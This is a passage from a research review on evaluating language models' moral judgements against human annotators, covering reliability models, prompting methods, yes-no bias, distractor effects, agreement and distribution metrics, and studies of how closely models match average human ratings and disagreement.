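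The reliability model uses the language model's answers to help estimate the labels that the language model is then scored against. The news passages have only 1.3 human annotations each on average, so the language model was often one of only two annotators. If the estimated truth leans towards its answers, the people who disagree with it will look less sensitive than they are. The models did rank highest on the news passages, although the crowd workers' lack of training could also explain that. A safer test would estimate the labels from the human answers alone and then score the language model against them.

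The ranking of people is uncertain as well. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, mapped which of the 23 Twitter coders had labelled the same tweets and found separate clusters of coders with few or no tweets in common. They concluded that the data cannot support a single scale of coder ability and tweet difficulty. Skorski and Landowska's model has no term for difficulty, so a coder who got ambiguous tweets may look less sensitive than one who got easy ones.

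### When disagreement is not a mistake

The reliability model treats disagreement between annotators as error about a hidden correct answer. This is a reasonable approximation for themes, because an annotator who disagrees with the others has often misread the text.

For verdicts, the assumption can produce seriously misleading estimates. Suppose five people judge many dilemmas like the one about the brother's graduate school fees. Three think that parents owe more to their children, and two think that family comes first. The model will treat the majority's view as the truth because it fits most of the answers. It will then estimate that the other two are poor at recognising an acceptable refusal, with a sensitivity of perhaps 0.2, even though they have understood every story and hold different values.

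Now suppose that only three people judge a new dilemma. One member of the majority finds the refusal acceptable, and both members of the minority find it wrong. Assume that the first person has a sensitivity of 0.9, that all three have a specificity of 0.9, and that acceptable and wrong refusals are equally common. The calculation gives a probability of 0.88 that the refusal is acceptable, even though two of the three people judged it wrong. The same method recovered the overlooked mention of care, but here it discounts two people's judgements because they disagreed with the majority in the past. Keeping the full distribution of judgements avoids this, and a plain majority vote at least counts each person once.

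The problem can also affect themes. Ren and colleagues found that the Twitter coders agreed less about authority, loyalty and purity (another name for sanctity) than about care and fairness. Earlier psychological research found that fewer people endorse those three than the other two, so some of the disagreement may come from the coders' own values. The reliability model could include an annotator's background, but Skorski and Landowska left it out because only the news collection had the necessary data.

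### From removing disagreement to predicting it

Developers who train a classifier to recognise moral themes face the same choice, because the classifier will reproduce whatever labels they give it. In an earlier approach, Mokhberian and colleagues proposed two "noise audits" to remove the disagreement first.

The first audit measures the entropy of each text's labels, which is 0 when all the annotators choose the same label and rises as their choices spread out. One tweet said that Freddie Gray, an unarmed man, needed spinal surgery after the police beat him, and that he died. Harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral got two votes each from the annotators, and authority and subversion got one each. The tweet's entropy is 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels, so the audit would discard it.

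The second audit checks individual labels. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether the text is closer to texts with the same label or to texts with a different one. It removes labels that seem out of place, but can keep the text if another annotator's label fits better.

Mokhberian and colleagues found that removing out-of-place labels improved classification on all three collections they tried, and that removing high-entropy texts clearly helped on Twitter. Removing the same amount at random did not help. However, they filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test set also lost its hardest cases, and some of the improvement probably comes from this easier test set. The filter can also remove real differences of opinion. For example, they say the labels for a tweet celebrating the arrest of the six officers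 depended on whether the annotator supported the police. They warn that such filtering could remove the answers of particular groups.

Ren and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict how each coder would label a tweet. They started with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that converts a tweet into 768 numbers. For each foundation, their baseline classifier uses those numbers to classify the tweet as expressing the virtue (such as care), the vice (such as harm) or neither, and gives the same answer for every coder.

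They then added an "annotator layer", in two versions. The simple version learns three adjustments for each coder, one for each possible answer, so a coder who often sees harm gets a higher score for harm on every tweet. With 23 coders, this adds only 69 numbers per foundation. The larger version condenses the tweet to 256 numbers and learns separate weights on them for each coder, so it can represent someone who sees harm in some kinds of tweet but not in others.

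On tweets held out of training, the baseline classifier had an average F1 score of 62.6 out of 100, the simple version 66.8 and the larger version 72.8. The larger version's biggest gains over the baseline were on purity (56.3 to 72.9) and authority (57.3 to 71.3), and its smallest was on fairness (69.7 to 74.9). A good part of the coders' disagreement must follow a pattern, because knowing who the coder was would not have helped if the disagreements were random slips.

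The pattern does not necessarily reflect moral differences. When Ren and colleagues replaced the simple version's adjustments with counts of how often each coder used each label, the predictions were about equally good. That part of the gain may mostly reflect that some people apply more labels than others. Coders also labelled different topics, and someone given hate speech would record more harm than someone given hurricane news. Ren and colleagues therefore compared four coders who had seen similar tweets. Two had similar tendencies on care but opposite ones on fairness, which a general habit of applying more or fewer labels would not explain. But without information about the coders' politics or background, nobody can tell whether those two differed in their values or in how they read the codebook.

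Predicting individual coders well did not help predict the group's label. Ren and colleagues had the classifier predict all 23 coders' answers for each tweet, averaged the predictions, and compared the result with the aggregated human label. The simple version did about as well as a baseline trained on aggregated labels, and the larger version did much worse. They blame gaps in the data, since the classifier had to guess how coders would label topics those coders had never seen. The comparison was also uneven, because the prediction covered 23 coders while the human label usually came from only three or four. The annotator layer covers only those 23 coders, so applying it to anyone else would first require labels from that person.

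## How a model is questioned and its agreement scored

### Its own verdict or a forecast

Researchers can ask a model for a verdict on the graduate school dilemma, meaning whether it is wrong for the writer not to pay, or for a forecast of how many of 100 American adults would call it wrong. A person can think the refusal is fine and still expect 60 people in 100 to condemn it. Disagreement with the majority is therefore a failed prediction only when the model was asked for a forecast.

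Studies often mix forecasts of other people's opinions with the respondent's own verdicts. The agreement labels in Social Chemistry 101 are forecasts, for example, so a researcher who compares them with a model's own opinion of a rule is comparing a forecast with a verdict. The prompt can also be ambiguous. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, told models that they were tools for evaluating moral dilemmas, then asked them to judge posts from r/AmItheAsshole using the forum's five verdicts. A model could give its own assessment or the verdict it expects from the forum, and the answer would not show which.

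Even a plain question about what a model would do can produce a prediction of what someone else would do. In another test, Shaw and colleagues asked which of two actions the model would take. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote out some reasoning first, and parts of this reasoning were about what the person in the story was likely to do, given the bad mood that an earlier experience might have caused.

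### Ways of getting an answer

Most studies use forced choice, in which the model must pick from a fixed list of answers, such as "wrong" and "acceptable". These answers are easy to count, but the model cannot reply that its judgement depends on details missing from the question.

Some researchers read the model's probabilities instead of its words. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. For scenarios with one action that follows a moral rule and one that breaks it, Shaw and colleagues added up the tokens that stood for the same answer, such as "A" and "a", and averaged over both orders of the options. They then calculated

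$$\text{probability of the moral action} = \frac{p(\text{follows the rule})}{p(\text{follows the rule}) + p(\text{breaks the rule})}$$

Dividing by the combined probability of the two actions can hide how likely the model is to refuse. Suppose a model gives 0.06 to the first action and 0.02 to the second, and spreads the other 0.92 over words that would begin a refusal. The formula gives 0.75, the same as for a model that gives 0.75 to the first action, 0.25 to the second and nothing to a refusal.

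In repeated sampling, researchers ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model draws each token according to its probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. If a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.95 as its immediate answer, about 95 of 100 calls at temperature 1 will return "wrong". That spread describes one model's behaviour on one prompt, and there is no particular reason for it to match the spread of opinion among people. Making more calls also doesn't increase the number of dilemmas tested. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made 1.35 million calls but treated the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis as the sample size.

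Persona prompting tries to reproduce the spread of human judgements by having the model answer as different people. The researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, a 70-year-old churchgoer from Texas, repeats this for many personas in census proportions, and counts the answers. The result depends on how well the model predicts the judgements of such people. If it gives every churchgoer the same answer, its responses will differ between groups but hardly within them, although real churchgoers disagree with one another.

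Researchers can also ask the model directly what share of a population would give each judgement, as Dillion and colleagues recommend. One call returns the whole distribution, and a model that always condemns the refusal can still estimate that 60% of Americans would condemn it. The prompt has to name the population, because "people" could mean Americans or Reddit users. The forecast also doesn't show what advice the model would give the writer if he asked.

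Refusals complicate all of these methods. Suppose a model declines to judge 20 of 100 dilemmas and matches the majority on 72 of the other 80. It scores 90% if researchers drop the refusals and 72% if they count them as misses. Dropping them probably inflates the score, since the model is likely to refuse the more difficult cases. Shaw and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by forbidding answers that began with "I cannot", which may produce choices in cases the model would normally refuse to judge. Huang recorded refusals separately and excluded two veterinary dilemmas from the main analysis because some companies' models refused them.

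### Yes-no bias

A model that approves of a course of action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes it. Research by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in 2025, which Huang builds on, found that models answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both far more often than people do.

The cause of the inconsistency is hard to identify, because "yes" is an affirmative verdict, a particular word, and usually the first option listed. A bias towards or away from any of these could produce it.

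Huang separated them using established dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and harming one person to help others. In each, one course does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. The study covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did first. The basic measure is

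$$b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when endorsing it requires a "yes", and $p_-$ is the probability when endorsing it requires a "no". A consistent model has a $b$ of 0. A model that always answers "no" has a $p_+$ of 0 and a $p_-$ of 1, so its $b$ is −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a $b$ of −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first and, as Huang's figures imply, −0.49 when it listed "no" first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no" regardless of order. Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option came last. The exact size is uncertain because fewer of the model's answers were readable than planned.

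Reversing the question and the printing order cannot separate a preference for the word "yes" from a preference for the affirmative answer, because the two always go together. Huang therefore replaced "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer. In the yes-no version, which varied only the wording and the order, GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had looked almost unbiased, with a $b$ of −0.08. With the neutral labels, it endorsed a course 42 percentage points more often when endorsing it meant giving the affirmative answer. The effect was between 16 and 42 points with other pairs of labels.

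These pulls matter most when the model is close to undecided. Huang fits the answers with the formula

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The model's stance on the dilemma, $\theta$, runs from −1 to 1 and comes from separate ratings of the two courses. $m$ measures how strongly the wording pushes the answer, and $s$ describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. Suppose $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2. A model with a stance of 0 endorses the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. This model would look consistent on a benchmark of obvious cases and unreliable on a benchmark of contested ones. If the dilemmas that divide people also tend to leave models undecided, yes-no questions are least trustworthy on the dilemmas where comparing models with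 people is most interesting.

Other ways of asking gave more consistent answers. Huang had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, in 24 versions, and also state a decision in their own words, which a separate model then sorted. Sorting models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the free-text decisions, and those decisions correlated with the ratings at 0.87 in the typical configuration. This agreement between methods suggests that forcing a "yes" or "no" causes much of the inconsistency, though it doesn't establish that either method captures a model's values. Reasoning also helped some models. It moved Sonnet 4.5's $b$ towards zero by 0.70 and cut Luna's pull towards the affirmative from 42 points to 22. The study used a small set of well-known dilemmas, so the sizes of these effects may differ for everyday conflicts like the one about the brother.

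### An unrelated story in the prompt

Text unrelated to the dilemma can also change a model's verdict. Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, each set split equally among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant story described a slow Saturday breakfast, and one unpleasant story a drunk stranger who grabs your sleeve outside a station. They put a story before each moral scenario, joined by the word "Later", and measured how the model's probabilities changed. The table gives the average probability of the moral action in scenarios with a clear answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

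| | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of "over 30%", comes from Llama, whose probability fell by 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of its starting value. A neutral story alone lowered it by 20.5 points, so most of the fall came from adding a paragraph of any kind, and the unpleasant content added about 9 points. Qwen's results are better evidence that emotional content matters, because neutral stories did not lower its probability and unpleasant ones lowered it by nearly 13 points compared with neutral ones. The pictures changed the probability by under 2 points.

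The shifts on 250 Reddit posts are more troubling for comparisons with people. Without a story, Qwen3 4B gave a 48.5% probability to the verdict that the poster alone was in the wrong. This fell to 22.1% after a neutral story and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. The same model could therefore look harsh or lenient compared with the forum, depending on whether the prompt included a paragraph about someone brushing her hair after a party. Shaw and colleagues conclude that unpleasant stories generally make models more disapproving. Qwen's "everyone is at fault" verdicts did rise, from 3.3% to 6.3%, but its verdicts against the poster alone fell by far more.

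GPT-4.1 shifted much less, with verdicts against the poster falling from 6.1% to 5.4%. The other three models are small, and all four are well behind the current leading models, so the large shifts may not appear in the models most people use. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. Shaw and colleagues also concede that irrelevance is partly a matter of opinion. For example, someone who has just been grabbed by a stranger might have some excuse for avoiding the next stranger.

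### Agreement and chance

The simplest score is the share of items on which the model's answers match the human labels. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if people and the model each call 90 of 100 acts wrong, they would agree on 82 acts on average by chance, so agreement on 84 is only slightly better than chance.

| | Model: wrong | Model: acceptable |
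|---|---|---|
| People: wrong | 82 | 8 |
| People: acceptable | 8 | 2 |

Agreement is 0.84, which sounds good. But if the model had handed out its 90 "wrong" labels at random, the two would still have agreed on 82 items on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the model achieves:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

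The low kappa reflects a real weakness, since the model recognised only 2 of the 10 acts that people found acceptable. A model that judged every act to be wrong would reach 0.90 agreement but have a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on how common each label is, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. Researchers also calculate chance agreement in different ways. Skorski and Landowska's collections mostly used the formula "twice the agreement minus one", which assumes that chance agreement is always one half and would give 0.68 here.

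### Ratings

When people and models rate acts on a scale, researchers often report a correlation. Suppose the average human ratings of five acts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model's are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, because the model puts the acts in the same order with the same relative spacing. But its ratings are twice as extreme and differ from the human averages by a mean of 1.2 points. A model would also have a correlation of 1 if it rated every act one point more harshly than people did.

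The average error, by contrast, may not show whether a model ranks the acts as people do. A model that rated all five acts 0 would also be wrong by 1.2 points on average, although its ratings would not separate the best act from the worst. Researchers need both measures to distinguish a model that ranks acts as people do but gives more extreme ratings from one that rates every act the same. The correlation also depends on which acts are chosen. If they range from charitable giving to murder, almost any model will rank them roughly as people do and get a high correlation.

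### Distances between spreads of answers

Researchers test whether the model reproduces people's disagreement by comparing the full set of human shares, $P$, with the model's shares, $Q$. Neither kappa nor a correlation between averages measures this.

Total variation distance adds up the differences between the shares and halves the sum:

$$TV(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the distribution of people's answers. If 60% of people answer "wrong", 40% answer "not wrong", and the model always answers "wrong", the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, even though the model matches the majority label.

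The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, $M$:

$$JS(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The measure runs from 0, when the model and the people give each answer equally often, to 1, when they have no answers in common. It gives extra weight to answers that one side uses and the other never does. Some studies report its square root, which is larger, so readers should check which version a paper uses. The table compares three invented models with people who split 60 to 40 in favour of "wrong".

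| Model's answers, wrong to acceptable | Matches the majority label | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 45 to 55 | No | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 20 to 80 | No | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A study that scored only the majority label would pick the model that splits 100 to 0, even though it has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence of the three. The model that splits 45 to 55 is by far the closest to people, but its most common answer differs from theirs. Total variation is the same for the 100 to 0 model and the third model, which also reverses the majority. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the third model because it gives both answers.

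Both measures ignore the order of the options. If every annotator rates an act 5 on a scale of wrongness from 1 to 5, a model that always answers 4 and a model that always answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1 from the annotators. The earth mover's distance accounts for order by measuring the least work needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other, where work is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. It is 1 for the model that answers 4 and 4 for the model that answers 1. However, it assumes that the steps on the scale are equally large, so the difference between "slightly wrong" and "wrong" counts the same as the difference between "wrong" and "very wrong".

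### How well could anyone do?

Even a model that matches the population exactly will look imperfect when compared with a small group of annotators. Suppose 60% of a population condemns the refusal and 60% of a model's answers do too. With three randomly chosen annotators, the average total variation distance between their split and the model's would be 0.23. With 30, it would still be about 0.07.

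Researchers compare the model's score with a "human ceiling", a measure of how well people agree with each other. A common method is split-half agreement. Researchers divide the annotators at random into two halves, correlate the halves' average answers across all the items, and repeat this with other random divisions. If the halves correlate at 0.80, a model that correlates with either half at 0.80 has done about as well as another group of that size. A model can score higher than this ceiling because both halves' averages contain chance variation. A model whose answers matched the true averages would have none, so it would correlate with either half at about 0.89 (the square root of 0.80).

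The ceiling is also calculated from the same pool of annotators. Even if two random halves of the 100 Americans who labelled the 400 Social Chemistry rules agreed very well, we couldn't infer anything about Americans over 70, because the pool had none.

### Can a model stand in for a person?

Researchers who want to use a model in place of an annotator need a way to decide whether it is good enough, as well as a score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each annotator in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining annotators.

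Suppose that, over 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 20, the person being compared with it does so on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good on 75% of the items and the person on 80%. Because a model is much cheaper, it may fall short by a margin, typically 10 points against crowd workers and 20 against experts. Here the model falls short by 5 points, which is within a 10-point margin, but with only 100 items this could be luck, since a model exactly at the margin would do at least this well about 23% of the time. The model therefore does not beat this annotator. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several comparisons at once.

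Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The comparison is fairer than asking whether a model always matches the majority, because individual people don't always match it either. But a pass means that the model can replace an annotator from this pool, and the pool's own judgements may be wrong.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which rules out most of the large datasets of moral judgements. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of the items, picks three human labels for each, and calculates how well the three agree. It then replaces one of the labels with the model's and recalculates the agreement. The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, but works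 for any number of annotators. Repeating the procedure hundreds of times shows how much the result varies by chance.

The model passes if the test can rule out, at the 5% level, a loss of agreement larger than

$$\varepsilon = 0.1 \times (1 - \text{human agreement})$$

On *Scruples*, where human agreement was 0.38, this allows agreement to fall by about 0.06. Replacing one label with an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.45, and an answer from the small Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, most of them not about morality, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. One dataset consisted of photographs with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions there, which isn't possible with moral verdicts. Eight of the nine entrants that were at least as accurate as the average person passed,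 and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

A model can pass this test by ignoring the minority view. If 60% of readers answer "wrong" and 40% disagree, two readers picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answers "wrong" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, so adding it raises the panel's agreement. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a two-sided version of the test that also fails models that raise agreement too much, but it needs considerably more items.

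Omar and colleagues also suggest running the test separately within each demographic group. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had labelled for safety. When the test drew annotators from the whole pool, four models passed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers then divided the annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, and only Gemma passed in every group. Gemini and Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and Luna failed in that group and two others.

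The failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests could fail one by chance, so they are weak evidence that these models misjudge what Latinx annotators consider unsafe. Human agreement on the conversations was also only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. The choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of group. Of the 11 models tried on these conversations, nine passed the original alternative annotator test, four passed the newer one, and two passed a third test that requires the model to be indistinguishable from a person. Researchers cannot run the group version on the Reddit verdicts in *Scruples* because the dataset does not identify who gave which label.

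## How well models match the average judgement and the disagreement around it

In 2023 Danica Dillion and three colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated in psychology studies. The scenarios included good acts, mildly wrong ones such as yelling at a server, and gravely wrong ones. The correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.95. According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), this result encouraged the idea of using models in place of human participants. Other researchers then raised two objections.

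### Extreme ratings and changed meanings

A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be much more extreme. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and his team compared predictions from two ChatGPT models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlation was high, but the models' predictions differed from the human average by a clear margin in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

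Schröder and colleagues object that the 2023 scenarios were too familiar. A language model learns from sequences of words, so it should handle prompts worded like its training text, but it may not respond as people do when similar words have a different meaning. They took 30 of the 2023 scenarios and changed a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter, to alter the meaning a great deal. They predicted that people's ratings would move more than the models'. The table shows four of the pairs, rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

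| Original act | People | GPT-4o-mini | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 | The same, to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | 2.56 | 3.70 | Paying them off before buying one's children food | −0.32 | 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers | −2.24 | −3.80 | Copying a classmate's notes about the exam | −1.27 | −2.37 |
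| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | −3.47 | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | 1.22 | −3.28 |

GPT-4o-mini's rating moved in the right direction for the copied notes but hardly changed for the shave or the children's food. The original items also support Grizzard's objection. In each of the first nine pairs that Schröder and colleagues list, the model rated the original act further from neutral than the human average, by a mean of 1.1 points.

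Schröder and colleagues report notable discrepancies between models' and people's answers, even for Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The models also differed greatly from one another in their ratings of the reworded items. Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check a model against human answers for every new use, which removes much of the saving from using models instead of people.

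### The reply of 2026

Dillion and colleagues replied in 2026 with a larger test. They rewrote 72 of the old scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the affected person was, or whether the act was intentional. Their 727 American participants rated the acts and said how confusing they found the wording. The typical errors in the table are the square roots of the average squared errors the researchers reported, in points on the same −4 to 4 scale.

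| Model | Correlation, old scenarios | Correlation, new scenarios | Typical error, old | Typical error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Over all 144 scenarios, the correlations ran from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The models' errors were slightly larger on the new versions, but the difference could be due to chance. This is good evidence against the strong form of the wording objection, because the new scenarios were probably not in the models' training data and the models' ratings still followed the changes in meaning.

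The results do less to answer Grizzard's objection. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen, a much smaller model, had the smallest errors. In Dillion and colleagues' split-half comparison, the average ratings that two groups of people gave a scenario differed by only 0.23 points. The models' typical errors were several times as large, even allowing for the extra weight that squaring gives to large errors. An error of a full point on a nine-point scale could matter for many purposes, although the researchers rightly point out that a difference too large to be chance may still be too small to matter.

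They also tested whether the models were too harsh or too lenient overall, and found no clear sign of either in the three newer models. This test can't detect exaggeration. If people rate a kindness 2 and a cruelty −2, and a model rates them 3.5 and −3.5, its average error is zero even though each rating is off by 1.5 points.

Dillion and colleagues argue that many of Schröder's reworded items were too strange to be a fair test. In one, a person rescues a tree from an injured kitten. Participants gave the reworded items an average confusion rating of 2.70, compared with 1.58 for Dillion's own new scenarios, and disagreed more about how to rate them. The four models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded items than on the originals. Once the researchers adjusted for how confusing the items were and how much people's ratings varied, the difference shrank to 0.44 points and was no longer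 statistically significant.

With only 30 pairs, that adjusted estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining difference and also with one as large as before. As Dillion and colleagues acknowledge, adjusting for how much people vary may also remove some real failures, since people vary more on difficult cases. Some items, such as the one about a mosquito in an elevator, were poor tests of moral judgement, but others were clear. For example, GPT-4o-mini's rating of paying off debts before feeding one's children was 4.1 points too high. The results probably mean that models handle most coherent rewordings well but sometimes fail badly on one that a person would find easy.

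Models may help researchers avoid confusing scenarios. GPT-5's estimates of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

On the survey of family values from 32 countries, the correlations were much lower. GPT-4.1's predicted averages correlated at 0.68 with the human averages when the researchers pooled all the countries, and at 0.60 when they treated each country separately. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 0.52 and 0.50. The human answers were published after both models' training data ended, but that data may well have included earlier editions of the survey.

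The lower correlations don't necessarily mean worse predictions. GPT-4.1's typical error on the pooled answers was about half a point, on scales such as the five steps from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Relative to the length of the scale, that is about the same as GPT-5's error of one point on the moral scenarios. But the scenarios range from generosity to cruelty, while average opinions about family life are closer together, so an error of the same relative size lowers the correlation more for the opinions.

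### The gap on Reddit dilemmas

An average also leaves out how much people differ. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings tend to lie from the average, was 1.8 points when Schröder's participants rated cutting off the elder's beard to shame him, and 0.04 points when GPT-4o-mini rated the same act over repeated runs.

Russo and colleagues studied this difference with Reddit verdicts. To keep the models they tested from recalling the original votes, they had GPT-4o-mini retell 22,451 posts without the forum's typical phrases. They then asked the same model three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only those it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas, or 7.2% of the posts, with about 32 human verdicts each. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly over five levels of consensus, from nearly even splits to near unanimity.

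The shares of "acceptable" verdicts from humans and models differed on average by about 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and more for the others. Pooling answers from all the models, which the researchers call a council, reduced the average gap to 0.22. Giving the model a different age and sex for each call produced a gap no smaller than the Claude models' gap.

The gap grew as human consensus fell. Russo and colleagues conclude that models reproduce human judgements only when people largely agree. But much of this pattern results from how the gap is measured. A model that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of one minus the consensus level. Its gap is 0.05 when 95% of commenters agree and 0.45 when 55% agree. The gap would therefore grow even if contested dilemmas were no harder for the model to judge.

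Chance also produces a gap, because each dilemma has so few answers. If commenters and the model are both evenly split and each side gives 32 answers, each share has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.088. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of 0.125 and an average absolute size of about 0.10. The table shows the results between these two benchmarks, which are calculated from the midpoint of each consensus level.

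| | Most contested fifth | All dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Council of models | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Matches people's split exactly, apart from chance | 0.10 | 0.08 |

On the most contested dilemmas, the GPT models did better than a model that always sides with the majority, so their verdicts must have varied on some of them. Over all the dilemmas they only equalled that model, so they must have done slightly worse on the less contested ones, presumably because they sometimes gave the minority's verdict. GPT-4o-mini's results at temperature 0 also suggest this. Its answers were nearly constant, but its gap of 0.34 was too large for a model that reliably picks the majority's side.

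So the growth of the gap is weak evidence by itself, but its size on contested dilemmas shows a real difference between models and people. The gap there is 0.34, more than three times what chance would produce. The models were all released before mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

### The values in the explanations

The commenters and the models also gave reasons for their verdicts. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values from these explanations, which produced 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They grouped these by meaning, and five human annotators helped to reduce the groups to 60 values.

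Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in people's. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% for models and 5.5% for people. In the graduate school dilemma, a model might repeatedly cite the writer's right to decide how to spend the money, while commenters also bring up the children's welfare, family tradition or being a role model.

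Some of this narrowness is unsurprising, because 32 explanations from one model are likely to be more alike than explanations from 32 people. The prompt also told the model to be an "impartial moral evaluator" and to explain itself concisely, which commenters had no reason to do.

Two of the paper's results are also hard to reconcile. Values outside the top ten make up about 65% of people's mentions and 18% of the models', so on average their share is about 3.5 times as large for people. Yet inclusivity, the first value in the paper's list of those that models most underuse, is only 41% more frequent among people. Both results can be right if each model explanation mentions at least two and a half times as many values as a human one, but the paper doesn't say whether they do. The finding that models use a narrower range of values is plausible, but how much narrower is uncertain.

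### Steering a model with human values

Russo and colleagues then tried to make the models' verdicts vary as people's do. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in all the human explanations.
2. Estimate how common each value is for each topic. A setting called α controls how closely these estimates stay to the overall counts.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there are human verdicts. A profile might give most weight to loyalty, some to care and a little to honesty.
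4. Ask the model for one verdict per profile, and tell it to judge entirely by that profile.

The profiles contain no information about how people voted on the dilemma. The average gap still fell from 22 percentage points with the council to 8, which the researchers report as a 64.3% improvement. In the most contested dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions also fell, from 81.6% to 51.3%.

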